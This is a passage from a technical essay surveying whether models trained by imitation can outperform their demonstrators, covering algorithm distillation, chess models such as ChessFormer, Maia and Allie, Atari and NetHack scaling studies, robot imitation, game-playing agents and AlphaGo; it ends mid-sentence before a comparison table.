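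Most of the tasks involved finding something invisible. In Dark Key-to-Door, an agent on a 9-by-9 grid had to find a hidden key and then a hidden door, with 50 steps per attempt. There are 6,561 possible combinations of key and door locations, and the transformer was trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. In Watermaze, the agent looked for a hidden platform in a three-dimensional pool using only camera images. The researchers recorded 4,000 training histories for this task.

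The frozen transformer, trained on whole histories, got better from one attempt to the next in every environment. On the grid tasks, it eventually matched a system that had trained by reward for a billion steps, and in Watermaze it came within 13% of that system. It needed a context covering about two to four attempts to learn nearly as well as possible. When Laskin and colleagues filled its context with a mediocre agent's attempts, it improved on them until its play was nearly perfect. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve between attempts.

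It also learned from fewer attempts than the agents it copied, partly because of how the researchers recorded the data. On the grid tasks, for example, the original method pooled the experience of 100 copies of an agent working in parallel, while each history showed only one copy's attempts. In another experiment, the researchers kept only every tenth attempt, so the recorded agent seemed to improve faster than it had.

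The transformer did not improve beyond the histories, and it finished with slightly lower scores than the original agents. Those agents had trained until they stopped improving, so the histories already contained nearly perfect play and the transformer had little left to discover.

Byrnes objects that papers in this field don't distinguish between learning a task from a teacher and learning how to learn. Every Key-to-Door task has the same rules, and only the locations of the key and door change. A transformer could do well by exploring until it finds both, then going straight to them on later attempts. That takes exploration and memory, but it isn't a general method for improving at tasks.

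Another of Laskin and colleagues' experiments is harder to dismiss. The transformer copied a standard rule for choosing among ten slot machines, which balances trying uncertain machines against using those that have paid well. The rewards were mostly on odd-numbered machines in training and even-numbered ones in the test. The transformer still did nearly as well as the rule, so it had learned something about how to find a good machine. A commenter on Byrnes's essay similarly reported that a small network trained to imitate the rule for 50 pulls kept learning successfully until the hundredth. However, the rule is a short formula and the task lasts only 100 pulls, so carrying it out with frozen weights is far easier than imitating a network that changes over millions of steps.

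Commenters also suggested later papers as counterexamples. *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* used learning histories from a single task, varied them by scrambling the inputs and actions, and tested the resulting model on quite different control tasks. One commenter thought a graph in the paper showed the copy outscoring its teacher. Byrnes replied that the copy had probably trained on later and better attempts than those in the graph. He compared this to watching a friend take twenty tries to beat a video game boss, then beating it in two. The commenter agreed that they had misread the graph but still thought, less confidently than before, that the results on other tasks might be real.

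OmniRL, another system discussed in the same exchange, was trained on randomly generated tasks and could adapt to unfamiliar ones. The commenter who cited it said it did not outperform decent agents trained directly on those tasks. Byrnes also examined a June 2025 paper on algorithm distillation and found that none of the four learning curves in its first figure showed the copy outperforming the teacher it had seen in its context.

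Byrnes proposes settling the matter with a small version of the AlphaZero test. Researchers would stop recording the teacher long before it finished learning, train a copy on these shortened histories, and see whether the copy kept improving as the teacher would have. He takes the lack of any such published result as a strong sign that the idea doesn't work. That seems too strong, since researchers who always record the teacher until it stops improving would never find out whether a copy can improve beyond the recordings.

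## Whether a chess model can outplay everyone it learned from

Chess is a good way to test whether a model trained only to imitate people can surpass them, because players have ratings and the website Lichess publishes their games. In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues trained small models on games by players below a chosen rating, then measured how well the models played. Two of the three models seemed to play better than anyone whose games they were trained on, and the third did not.

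### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues call their models ChessFormers. (Monroe and colleagues later gave nearly the same name to the unrelated design behind Maia-3.) Each ChessFormer has 50 million parameters and learned from human games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. The researchers started with about a billion games, then removed players rated above a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500.

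The models trained only on written games, with no board or rules. The text included each game's result but no player ratings, and training used no reward. The models could write anything, including illegal moves, and a model lost the game if it failed to write a legal move five times in a row.

Each ChessFormer played 100 games against each of three weakened settings of Stockfish, a chess program. To rate these settings, the researchers first had them play several hundred games on Lichess against the Maia bots, which imitate people of particular ratings. The resulting ratings were 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of error of about 45 to 59 points.

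At a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. (Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues put the model capped at 1000 at about 1450.) Both models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the majority-vote theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

By the Elo formula in the previous section, a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93 points in 100 games, counting a draw as half a point. A player rated 200 points above should score about 76. So if these ratings are right, the first model would beat the highest-rated players it learned from by a wide margin, and the second would beat those it learned from by a smaller one. These figures are approximate because Lichess uses Glicko-2, a descendant of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each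 rating is.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) gives the average Lichess rating as 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. The first ChessFormer, with a rating of 1500, therefore learned from roughly the weakest 5% of players and ended up about as good as the average one.

### Where the extra strength comes from

To see what the low temperature changed, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games between the model capped at 1000 and Stockfish at its weakest setting. In each position, they sampled 100 moves from the same model at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish's evaluation to estimate the chance of winning after each move.

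| Temperature | Estimated chance of winning | Plays Stockfish's best move | Plays one of Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The lowest temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move. This matters because the model makes about 38 moves a game, and each one is a chance to avoid a mistake. Even at this temperature, its move differs from Stockfish's first choice in seven positions out of ten, so its improvement comes largely from playing fewer bad moves.

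In some positions the gain was above five points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the low temperature helps a lot in a few positions rather than a little in all of them. With an average of about two points, the gains seem only mildly concentrated, but the conclusion fits how weak players lose, since they often play reasonably for a while and then make one terrible move.

In one of the paper's examples, a player's queen can capture either a bishop or a rook, but both captures lose the queen on the next turn. As the temperature falls, the model settles on a third move, which takes a pawn and gives check. Weak players who think a piece is free may split between the two captures, so that the safe move is chosen more often than either.

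A low temperature also suppresses the model's own errors, such as illegal moves. But removing those alone would only bring the model closer to the level of the players it imitates. To get 450 points above them, it presumably also has to avoid some of their mistakes.

The model does all this by more reliably playing the moves that people rated below 1000 already play. Zhang and colleagues added their caveat about novel solutions because they thought people worried about superintelligence might cite their work as evidence of a threat.

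### Why the third model failed

Zhang and colleagues think the model capped at 1500 failed because its demonstrators' moves were not varied enough. They measured variety by the entropy of the moves that people played in a position, divided by the highest value it could have:

$$\frac{-\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)}{\log_2 n}$$

Here $p(y)$ is the share of players who chose move $y$, and $n$ is the number of legal moves. The measure is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if players spread evenly over all legal moves. In the earlier example, where players split six to three to one, the entropy is 1.30 bits. With 30 legal moves, the maximum is 4.91 bits, so the measure is 0.26.

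The researchers sampled a million games from each dataset and looked at positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 2,700 to 3,200 per dataset. On average, the moves in these positions varied most under the 1000 cap and least under the 1500 cap. The researchers suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player with random mistakes added, but that 1500 players don't differ from 2000 players in the same way.

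This is plausible, but the measurement supports it only weakly. Most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so the measure covers openings, the start of the middlegame and some endgames, but leaves out most of the middlegame, where many games are decided. It also doesn't separate good variety from bad, since players may choose different moves because all of them are fine, or the same move because it is a tempting mistake. With only three datasets, anything else that changes with rating would fit the results just as well.

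There is some evidence against the idea that all three models ended up near 1500 because a network this small can't play any better without seeing the board. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) tested an earlier model by Adam Karvonen, whose code Zhang and colleagues built on. It estimates that Karvonen's model plays at about 2000 when it has White, because a strong engine always had White in its training games. By contrast, *Mixture of Masters* (2026) reports that a plain 50-million-parameter model of this kind plays legal moves 99.8% of the time and has a rating of about 1300. A small model that reads only move lists can apparently get well past 1500 if it has better moves to copy.

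### The Maia models

The Maia bots, which Zhang and colleagues used to calibrate Stockfish, also test whether a chess model can outplay everyone it learned from. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg describe nine models, each trained on games between players in one 100-point rating band, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. The models use a network design from AlphaZero but learn only from human games, and they choose moves without looking ahead.

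In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues told Lichess users that every Maia plays above the level of the games it was trained on. They compared playing the weakest Maia to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

The bots' public ratings support this for the weaker models only. In mid-2024, Lichess rated the bot trained on 1100-rated players at 1432 in blitz (fast games) and 1513 in rapid (slower games), and the bot trained on 1500-rated players at 1662 in rapid. But the bot trained on 1900-rated players had a blitz rating of only 1644, and its Lichess profile showed just 1686 in April 2026. From the weakest bot to the strongest, the training players' ratings rise by 800 points, while the bots' 2024 blitz ratings rise by 212.

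*Transcendence* found the same pattern, a large gain for weak players that shrinks as the players get stronger. Two commenters under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* had already drawn opposite conclusions from models like these. One cited the weaker Maias as evidence that language models can surpass people. The other cited the difficulty of reaching human level by imitating good chess players as evidence that something more than imitation is needed. Both seem partly right, the first about imitating weak players and the second about imitating strong ones.

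The other commenter was relying on *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which offers an explanation that doesn't depend on variety. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a network that picks a move immediately may not be able to reproduce the results. The strongest Maia matched its human targets only in bullet, the fastest kind of game, where people have little time to calculate.

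Jacob and colleagues tested the idea by letting the Maias look ahead through 50 simulated continuations per move. This made the models considerably stronger. It also helped them predict the moves of the players they had learned from, and the better those players were, the more it helped. The weakest model's accuracy rose from 51.1% to at most 51.3%, while the strongest model's rose from 53.2% to 54.3%.

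Some mistakes also remain after a vote because so many people make them. When a person commits a terrible blunder, such as leaving a queen to be taken, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time, according to Anderson and colleagues. In another of their examples, the models predict that players rated below about 1500 will make a tempting but wrong pawn move, so a vote among those players would choose it too.

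### Learning from stronger players

A cap of 1500 leaves out nearly everyone who is good at chess. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million Lichess blitz games, with roughly equal numbers from every skill level. (The lead author is a different Zhang.) Allie has 355 million parameters, seven times as many as a ChessFormer. It sees both players' ratings, so a user can ask it to play like someone rated 2500, which is about grandmaster level.

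Different versions of Allie played 7,483 games against 2,412 people. Against opponents rated about 2500, they performed as follows:

| Version | Performance rating against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|
| Draws moves at random from its probabilities (temperature 1) | 2136 |
| Always plays the most probable move | 2260 |
| Looks ahead, with the same effort on every move | 2318 |
| Looks ahead more where a person would think longer | 2528 |

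Always choosing the most probable move still helped Allie by 124 points, but left it well short of the players it was imitating, and it lost three-quarters of its games against people rated above 2400. A version that looked ahead closed the gap. It learned everything from human games, including how to judge who is winning, which it learned by predicting the results. But it no longer just plays the move a person would probably play, so its success is evidence of what search can add to imitation.

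*CHSM8* (2026) reports an even larger shortfall. The researchers took a chess model rated 1886, trained only to predict, and further trained a separate copy on the games of each of 14 players, including Hikaru Nakamura and Wesley So, two of the world's strongest grandmasters. The copies generally became a little better at predicting their player's moves, but all stayed within 40 points of the original model's rating. The copy trained on So's games reached 1910, and the one trained on Nakamura's was slightly weaker than the original.

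Each copy learned from only 1,000 to 10,000 of a player's games, so it may have picked up the player's habits without seeing enough to learn how that player chooses good moves. Still, a world-class demonstrator isn't enough to make an imitator strong.

### Learning from an engine

Some chess models that use no search play far better than any of these, but they learned from a computer. At full strength, Stockfish was rated 3652 in April 2026 on a list for computer programs, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026).

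The best-known example is a transformer from Google DeepMind. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took the positions from ten million human games but ignored the moves people had chosen. They gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. Their 270-million-parameter model learned to predict these 15.3 billion estimates, and it plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

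The model reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, far above most of the people whose games supplied its training positions. But it learned how to judge those positions from Stockfish, a chess engine, rather than from the human players.

When both are rated on games against bots, the model is weaker than Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues give it a rating of 2299, which is 414 points below the 2713 they give the version of Stockfish that produced the estimates. That gap corresponds to scoring about 8 points in 100 games against Stockfish. The model's higher rating doesn't show that it surpassed Stockfish, because that rating didn't come from games against bots. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a perfect copy of Stockfish is still out of reach.

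*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* describes a later model of the same kind, trained for 200,000 steps instead of ten million, and estimates its rating at 2682 based on games against various levels of Stockfish. So the high rating does not depend on one laboratory's evaluation.

These results weaken the claim that a network must look ahead to play well. A network with no search can choose strong moves if its training data contain an evaluation of every option. A record of a human game shows only the move played in each position, not how close the alternatives were in strength or whether the move was a mistake. That makes it much harder for an imitator to learn what a grandmaster's calculation would have found.

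The same network design can imitate a beginner or help defeat the strongest chess engines, depending on its training data. Monroe and colleagues trained one design on human games to make Maia-3, which predicts people's moves. They also trained it on games that an engine played against itself, and this version added more than 100 rating points to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method. Versions of Leela with this design beat Stockfish in major tournaments.

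Language models that play chess well in 2026 also have help from search. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) describes a model called Queen whose rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds of "search distillation", in which a model learns from the results of looking ahead. That rise doesn't show what the model could have learned from people's games alone.

### How far to trust the ratings

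The claim that the ChessFormers surpassed their demonstrators depends on comparing ratings earned in different ways. The demonstrators earned theirs against other people, while the models earned theirs against Stockfish, whose own ratings came from games against the Maia bots. An error at any of these steps could make a model look better or worse than it is.

Such errors can be large. The previous section gave two ratings for one model, 2895 and 2299, which are almost 600 points apart because they were measured against different opponents. In the Allie study, the version that always plays the most probable move for a player rated 2500 performed at 2260 against opponents rated 2500 but at only 1799 against opponents rated 1100. A strong program that occasionally makes a silly mistake can lose a few games to weak players, and each of those losses lowers its estimated rating a lot.

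The Maia bots' public ratings are an unreliable measure of their strength. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives the weakest bot's blitz rating as 1487, compared with 1432 in 2024. In the Allie study, the Maia models performed at 2138 against 2500-rated players, over 450 points above the strongest bot's public blitz rating. They were also roughly even with opponents of their own level up to about 2100, so the strongest Maia may not fall as far short of the players it learned from as Jacob and colleagues thought. A bot that always plays the same move in the same position may also lose rating points to people who find one winning game and repeat it. Ruoss and colleagues randomised their model's opening moves to prevent this.

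All three Stockfish settings were rated above 1500, so the ChessFormers faced opponents much stronger than the players they learned from. If their ratings depended on the opponent as much as Allie's did, the model capped at 1000 would perform at about 1170 against people rated 1000, and the model capped at 1300 at about 1320 against people rated 1300. This correction is very crude, and the DeepMind model's higher rating against humans suggests a correction in the opposite direction. Still, it suggests that the model capped at 1000 would probably still perform above its cap against human opponents, while the model capped at 1300 might not.

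The human ratings are uncertain too. Some people rated below 1000 are better than their ratings suggest because they have recently lost more than usual. New Lichess accounts start at 1500, according to *Maia-2* (2024), which describes a later version of Maia, so a rating near 1500 may mean only that the player hasn't played enough games to get an accurate rating. People also lose games by running out of time, which lowers their ratings without making their moves any worse, while a ChessFormer plays without a clock.

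None of these problems alone seems large enough to explain the 450-point gap, though several together might explain much of the 200-point gap. Zhang and colleagues could settle the matter more directly by having each model play several hundred games against people rated just below its cap.

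## Whether scores level off at the demonstrator as data grows

The chess models that fell short of their demonstrators may have been too small or trained on too few games. Researchers can check this by repeatedly enlarging a model and its training data to see whether its score levels off below the demonstrator's, levels off at it, or keeps rising. Video games suit this test because the imitator and the demonstrator can play under the same conditions and earn points on the same scale.

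### Scaling up on Atari and NetHack

Tuyls and colleagues ran the test on eight Atari games, including Breakout, Boxing and Space Invaders, and on the dungeon game NetHack. For each Atari game, they trained a demonstrator by reinforcement learning and recorded about a billion of its moves. The imitators they trained on these recordings had between 1,000 and 5 million parameters. For NetHack, the demonstrator was the hand-written program AutoAscend. The researchers extended an existing dataset of about 3 billion AutoAscend moves to 55 billion. The NetHack imitators had between 200,000 and 200 million parameters.

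The same amount of computation can train a large model on few examples or a small model on many. For each computing budget, the researchers therefore trained models of several sizes and noted which did best. They repeated this with budgets ranging from $10^{14}$ to $5 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. In every game, the best loss fell smoothly as the budget grew, following a power law plus a constant:

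$$L = aC^{g} + b$$

Here $C$ is the amount of computation, and $a$, $b$ and $g$ are fitted numbers, with $g$ negative. Every tenfold increase in computation shrinks the first term by the same factor, but $b$ stays the same. On NetHack, the best model size grew roughly as $C^{0.61}$ and the best amount of data as $C^{0.39}$. So with ten times the computation, the best choice was a model about four times as large, trained on about two and a half times as much data.

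The researchers then had the models play, averaging scores over 100 games for each Atari model and at least 500 for each NetHack model. In every game, a lower loss went with a higher return (the total score). In de Haan and colleagues' Pong experiment, by contrast, the imitator that predicted better played worse, but that imitator also received the demonstrator's previous action as input. Tuyls and colleagues' models for a given game all received the same kind of input and differed only in size and training.

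The best return for each budget followed the inverse of a power law plus a constant, with its own fitted values of $a$, $b$ and $g$:

$$R = \frac{1}{aC^{g} + b}$$

Because $g$ is negative, $aC^g$ approaches zero as computation grows, and the return approaches $1/b$.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ceiling $1/b$ is 17,000, the model now scores 8,500, and $g$ is −0.3. The score is half the ceiling, so $aC^g$ equals $b$. Ten times the computation multiplies $aC^g$ by $10^{-0.3}$, or about 0.50, which raises the score to 17,000/1.50, or about 11,300. A hundred times the computation multiplies it by about 0.25, which raises the score to about 13,600. The first tenfold increase adds about 2,800 points and the second about 2,300, and further increases bring the score closer to 17,000 but never past it.

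This formula has a ceiling whenever $b$ is positive, so a good fit doesn't show that the demonstrator sets the ceiling. Showing that requires comparing the imitators' scores with the demonstrator's.

### Where the scores stopped

The imitators reached their demonstrator's average score on seven of the eight Atari games. On the eighth, Space Invaders, Tuyls and colleagues did not use enough computation to reach it. They conclude that Atari scores level off at the demonstrator's average, and they don't expect more computation to raise scores on the other seven games. This ceiling depends on how good the demonstrator is. Their Breakout demonstrator was superhuman, so an imitator that equalled it could beat people without surpassing the demonstrator.

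On NetHack, the researchers used their fitted curves to predict the scores of models trained on 40 billion and 55 billion moves, then trained those models. The models scored slightly higher than predicted. The best imitator averaged 7,784 points when playing a human monk, one of the game's starting characters, compared with 4,504 for the best earlier imitator. AutoAscend, the demonstrator, averages 17,274 with the same character, so the imitator scored about 45% as much. Tuyls and colleagues expect the NetHack curve to flatten well before it reaches AutoAscend's level, which would make the 17,000 ceiling in the illustration too high.

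One possible reason is that the imitators lack information that AutoAscend uses. AutoAscend keeps track of much of what happened earlier in the game. The imitators' loss fell considerably as the researchers gave them more of the past as input, up to about 4,096 steps. It fell again when they were given the character's inventory, which most earlier imitators lacked. If AutoAscend chooses a move based on information the imitator doesn't have, more recordings of such moves won't reveal the reason.

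AutoAscend outscores most human players, though it is far below the human average of about 127,000 points. *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) covers 1.5 million games that nearly 50,000 people played on a public server. A small number of very successful games pull up the human average, and the median game scored only 836. Across all starting characters, AutoAscend has a mean score of 10,105 and a median of 5,422, which puts it just within the top 15% of players by mean score and the top 7% by median.

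Many of those players tried only a few games. Among players who had once scored at least 2,000 points, AutoAscend ranked in the top third by mean score. Even so, an imitator with less than half of AutoAscend's score could easily score higher than people do in most of their games.

### What a single demonstrator can't show

Each dataset in Tuyls and colleagues' study came from one program, so the imitators had no other demonstrators' skills to select or combine. Denoising can work with a single demonstrator, but only if the demonstrator's mistakes vary. AutoAscend follows fixed rules, so it probably makes the same mistake each time it faces the same situation, and picking its most common move would repeat that mistake. The Atari demonstrators may have varied their moves more, but the study examined the effects of scale, not of sampling temperature.

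Proposition 1 implies that a perfect imitator of a single demonstrator gets the same score as the demonstrator. The Atari results match this closely, which is evidence against the idea that making a model larger is enough for it to outscore a single demonstrator. They don't conflict with the results for the ChessFormers trained on weak players, because those models learned from many different people, whose mistakes could cancel out.

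*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (2026) also found that more data made a clone a closer copy of its source. It studied Hanabi, a card game in which players cooperate by giving hints. The correlation between the clone's playing conventions and its source's rose from 0.84 with 1,858 training games to 0.92 with 5,000 and 0.97 with 20,000. This measures style, and a clone could match its source's conventions yet score differently. But it shows that extra data from the same source mainly makes the imitation more faithful.

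Human NetHack games would make a better test of pooling. Tuyls and colleagues point out that these games come from many players of different skill levels and include wins. However, the server recorded the players' screens but not their key presses, so researchers would have to infer the key presses before training a model to copy them.

### Robots need new settings more than extra repetitions

"More data" can mean more recordings of the same situation or recordings of new ones. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) compared the two. People used a hand-held gripper to record over 40,000 demonstrations of household tasks, such as pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat. The researchers tested the robots more than 15,000 times, in rooms or with objects not in the training data. A tester awarded up to three points for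 each step of a task, and the researchers converted the total into a score $S$ between 0 and 1.

The robot's shortfall from a perfect score followed an approximate power law:

$$1 - S = \beta X^{\alpha}$$

Here $X$ is the number of different objects, environments, or pairs of an environment and its own object, and $\alpha$ is negative. With 32 pairs, the robot scored about 0.93 on the mouse task in new environments with new objects. The fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs, about 37 times as many. The researchers had not tested this prediction.

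Further demonstrations in the same settings soon stopped helping. With 8, 16 and 32 pairs, scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, or 400, 800 and 1,600 in total. In another dataset, with over 6,400 demonstrations from 16 environments, performance levelled off at about 800 demonstrations. The robot could still improve with demonstrations from new rooms, so these plateaus did not show that imitation had reached its limit.

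With 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations for each, the robots succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of attempts at four tasks, which also included folding towels and unplugging a charger. People rarely fail to unplug a charger, so the robots were presumably still below their demonstrators. The scoring also leaves little room to surpass a person, because completing every step correctly earns full marks.

The link between prediction and performance was weaker here than in Atari and NetHack. The robots' average error in predicting human movements often did not correlate with how well they did the task, so a low error may be a poor guide to whether a robot is approaching human skill.

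The robot's vision network also affected its score. In one comparison, the robot scored 0.90 at pouring water with a large vision network that had already learned from other images. When the researchers trained the same network from scratch on the demonstrations, the robot scored 0.03. With a smaller vision network, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.66, while enlarging the part that chooses movements didn't help. So a curve that flattens may reflect what the robot can recognise as well as what its demonstrators could do.

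### A million frames of good driving

In one extreme case, more data stopped helping. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, whose work on compounding errors appeared earlier, trained a network to play the racing game SuperTuxKart by copying Ross's driving. The network crashed as often after a million frames of his driving as it had after a few thousand. The newsletter Understanding AI retells this story from Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*.

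Ross rarely strayed from the middle of the track, so his recordings had few examples of how to get back to it, and the network's errors compounded. To fix this, Ross and the network took turns at the controls, and the network trained on his corrections, a method similar to DAgger. By its third lap, it was driving almost flawlessly. The corrections brought the network much closer to Ross's level, which it had been far below after training on the first set of recordings.

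Understanding AI uses this example to argue that Tesla's recordings from millions of customers' cars may be less of an advantage than they seem. The article was written when Waymo's cars had driven a little over 22 million miles without a human driver. It does not compare the skill of any road-driving imitator with that of its demonstrators, but it identifies a problem that gets worse as a car improves.

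Suppose drivers take over once every ten miles for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, such as wanting to stop for a break. If the car makes a mistake every mile, about nine in ten takeovers are responses to mistakes. If it makes one every 1,000 miles, only about one in 100 is. So as the car gets closer to human level, developers have to sort through far more recordings to find the useful corrections.

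More data doesn't correct mistakes that many demonstrators share, either. A reader of the article described a junction where only about half of drivers stop at the stop sign. More recordings of the same drivers would only give a model a better estimate of how often people break the rule.

### Large models trained on people playing video games

For *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) collected over 8,300 hours of play from experienced players of a range of 3D games. They trained models with up to 1.2 billion parameters to choose key presses and mouse movements from the screen image, twenty times a second. The recordings also included a small number of human corrections, like those that helped in SuperTuxKart.

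Their test loss, measured as the perplexity of key presses, fell as a power law toward a floor of about 1.11. For the largest model, ten times as much data closed roughly 42% of the remaining gap to that floor. A perplexity so close to 1 means the next key press is usually easy to predict, probably because players hold the same keys down for many frames in a row. The average may therefore be a poor measure of how well the models predict the moments when a skilled player does something unexpected.

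Larger models trained on more data also relied less on misleading cues. To measure this, Yue and colleagues swapped some screen images for images from other scenes in the same game and checked how much the model's predictions changed. If a model mainly repeats its previous key press, its predictions should hardly change. The predictions generally changed more for larger models and for models trained on more data, except when data were very scarce. This suggests that scale can reduce one of the faults that keep imitators below their demonstrators, though it doesn't show that imitators can surpass their demonstrators.

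Yue and colleagues describe their best model as competitive with human play, but their evidence is fairly weak. They judged the gameplay themselves, comparing videos of different models without knowing which model was which, and showed the best of three attempts from each starting point. In a Quake maze where a player must press three red buttons to open a door, the models consistently failed to press all three unless they received a written instruction. Yue and colleagues say their model plays well in simple games that need little planning. This doesn't establish that it matched its experienced demonstrators overall, and in the maze it probably played worse than they did.

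The model *NitroGen* was trained on an even larger dataset, 40,000 hours of public internet videos covering more than 1,000 games. Because the videos show many players, a model could combine their skills, which it couldn't do with recordings of AutoAscend alone. To find out whether this works, researchers would need to compare the model's scores with those of the players in the videos, including the best of them.

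*Lumine* (2025), from ByteDance's research group Seed, comes closer to such a comparison. The researchers started with a seven-billion-parameter model that could already process text and images. They trained it on 1,731 hours of people playing *Genshin Impact*, an open-world adventure game, then on 200 hours of play matched to instructions and 15 hours with written reasoning. They measured how long it took to complete missions in this game and two others:

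| Mission | Lumine | Expert players | New players |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Genshin Impact*, Act I | 56 minutes | 53 minutes | 78 minutes |
| *Genshin Impact*, Acts II and III | 4.7 hours | 3.6 hours | — |
| *Wuthering Waves*, first two missions | 107 minutes | — | 101 minutes |
| *Honkai: Star Rail*, first chapter and start of the second | 7 hours | — | 4.7 hours |

In the first mission, Lumine nearly matched experts who had played the same part of the story within the previous week, and it was much faster than new players. It took about 30% longer than experts on the next two acts, which were in its gameplay recordings but not in its reasoning examples. It had no training on the other two games, where it finished the missions but was slower than people playing them for the first time.

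Lumine roughly reached expert level on one mission but stayed below it on the longer ones. The experts may not have been the people whose play it learned from, so this compares Lumine with its demonstrators only indirectly. Completion time is also an imperfect measure of skill, since some people skip the dialogue and others stop to explore.

The researchers compared models of two sizes. Beyond about 1,200 hours of recordings, the two-billion-parameter model got worse at the test tasks even though its training loss kept falling, while the seven-billion-parameter model kept improving on both. A falling loss therefore does not always mean better play, although the two were closely linked in Tuyls and colleagues' experiments.

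The researchers traced much of the time Lumine lost on the later acts to specific weaknesses. It usually walked long distances instead of teleporting, and it rarely restored its characters' health. The reasoning data, which covered only the first hour or so of the game, had no examples of teleporting or healing. Apart from its own written reasoning, Lumine also remembered only the last four seconds or so of play, so it would start a detour around a wall, forget that the direct route was blocked, and turn back. Examples from later in the game might teach it to teleport and heal, but it would probably need a longer memory to complete the detour.

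## How much reward adds to imitation

The Atari and NetHack imitators learned to match recorded moves and received no reward for scoring points. Reinforcement learning trains on the score itself, so it can favour moves that no demonstrator would have made. The best way to measure what reward training adds is to compare a system trained only by imitation with an otherwise identical one that was then trained on reward. Published comparisons are rarely this well controlled, but a few come close.

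### AlphaGo with and without reward

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Imitation alone had produced respectable Go programs before AlphaGo. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) trained a network on professional games, and it predicted the expert's move in 55% of positions, as accurately as a human player ranked 6 dan. When it played the moves it predicted, without looking ahead, it won 97% of its games against GnuGo, an older program that does look ahead.

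Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, built AlphaGo's first network in much the same way. It learned from 30 million positions on the KGS Go server and predicted 57.0% of the human moves in games it had not seen. The researchers then made a copy of it and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. For each move $a$ that the copy made in a position $s$, training changed its weights $\rho$ in proportion to

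$$z\,\frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a \mid s)}{\partial \rho}$$

Here $p_\rho(a \mid s)$ is the probability the copy gave the move, and $z$ is +1 if the copy won the game and −1 if it lost. The imitation stage uses the same rule, but without $z$ and with the human's move as $a$. So imitation makes the human's move more likely whoever won the game, while reward training makes the copy's own moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss.

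The reward-trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the network it started from. On the rating scale that Silver and colleagues used, a 79% chance of winning corresponds to a gap of 230 points, or roughly one amateur rank. So reward training made the network a little more than one rank stronger.

The copy also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program at the time, which simulated 100,000 continuations for each move. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11%. Most of that difference may not be due to reward, because AlphaGo's own imitation network was probably already far better than earlier ones. It lost four games in five to the copy, but if Elo ratings add up as they are supposed to, it should still win a bit over half its games against Pachi.

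The full AlphaGo also looked ahead, which required a second network to judge who was winning. Training this network on the human games from KGS worked poorly because it memorised their results, with an average squared error of 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Silver and colleagues therefore had the reward-trained copy play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each. A network trained on these positions had an error of about 0.23 on both positions it had seen and new ones.

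The imitation network was weaker than the reward-trained copy but better at suggesting moves for the search to examine. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people choose among a variety of promising moves, while reward training concentrates on the single best one. AlphaGo therefore used the imitation network to decide which moves to consider, and a network trained on the program's own games to help judge them. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, four games to one.

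### The same network with two teachers

AlphaGo Zero, a successor from 2017, used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started it from random play with only the rules. Before each move, it ran 1,600 simulated continuations guided by its network, and this search usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then minimised

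$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the network if its forecast $v$ differs from the game's result $z$. In the second term, $\pi_a$ is the probability that the search assigned to move $a$, and $p_a$ is the probability that the network assigned to that move. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small.

The second term is the cross-entropy loss of ordinary imitation learning. AlphaGo Zero's network is therefore also an imitator, and its demonstrator is the same network with search added. Once the network plays as well as the search did, a new search using the improved network finds still better moves, so the demonstrator keeps improving, unlike a fixed collection of human games.

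This makes possible an unusually fair comparison. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design, with nearly the same loss, to predict moves from human games on KGS. After three days of training, the two networks compared as follows on professional games:

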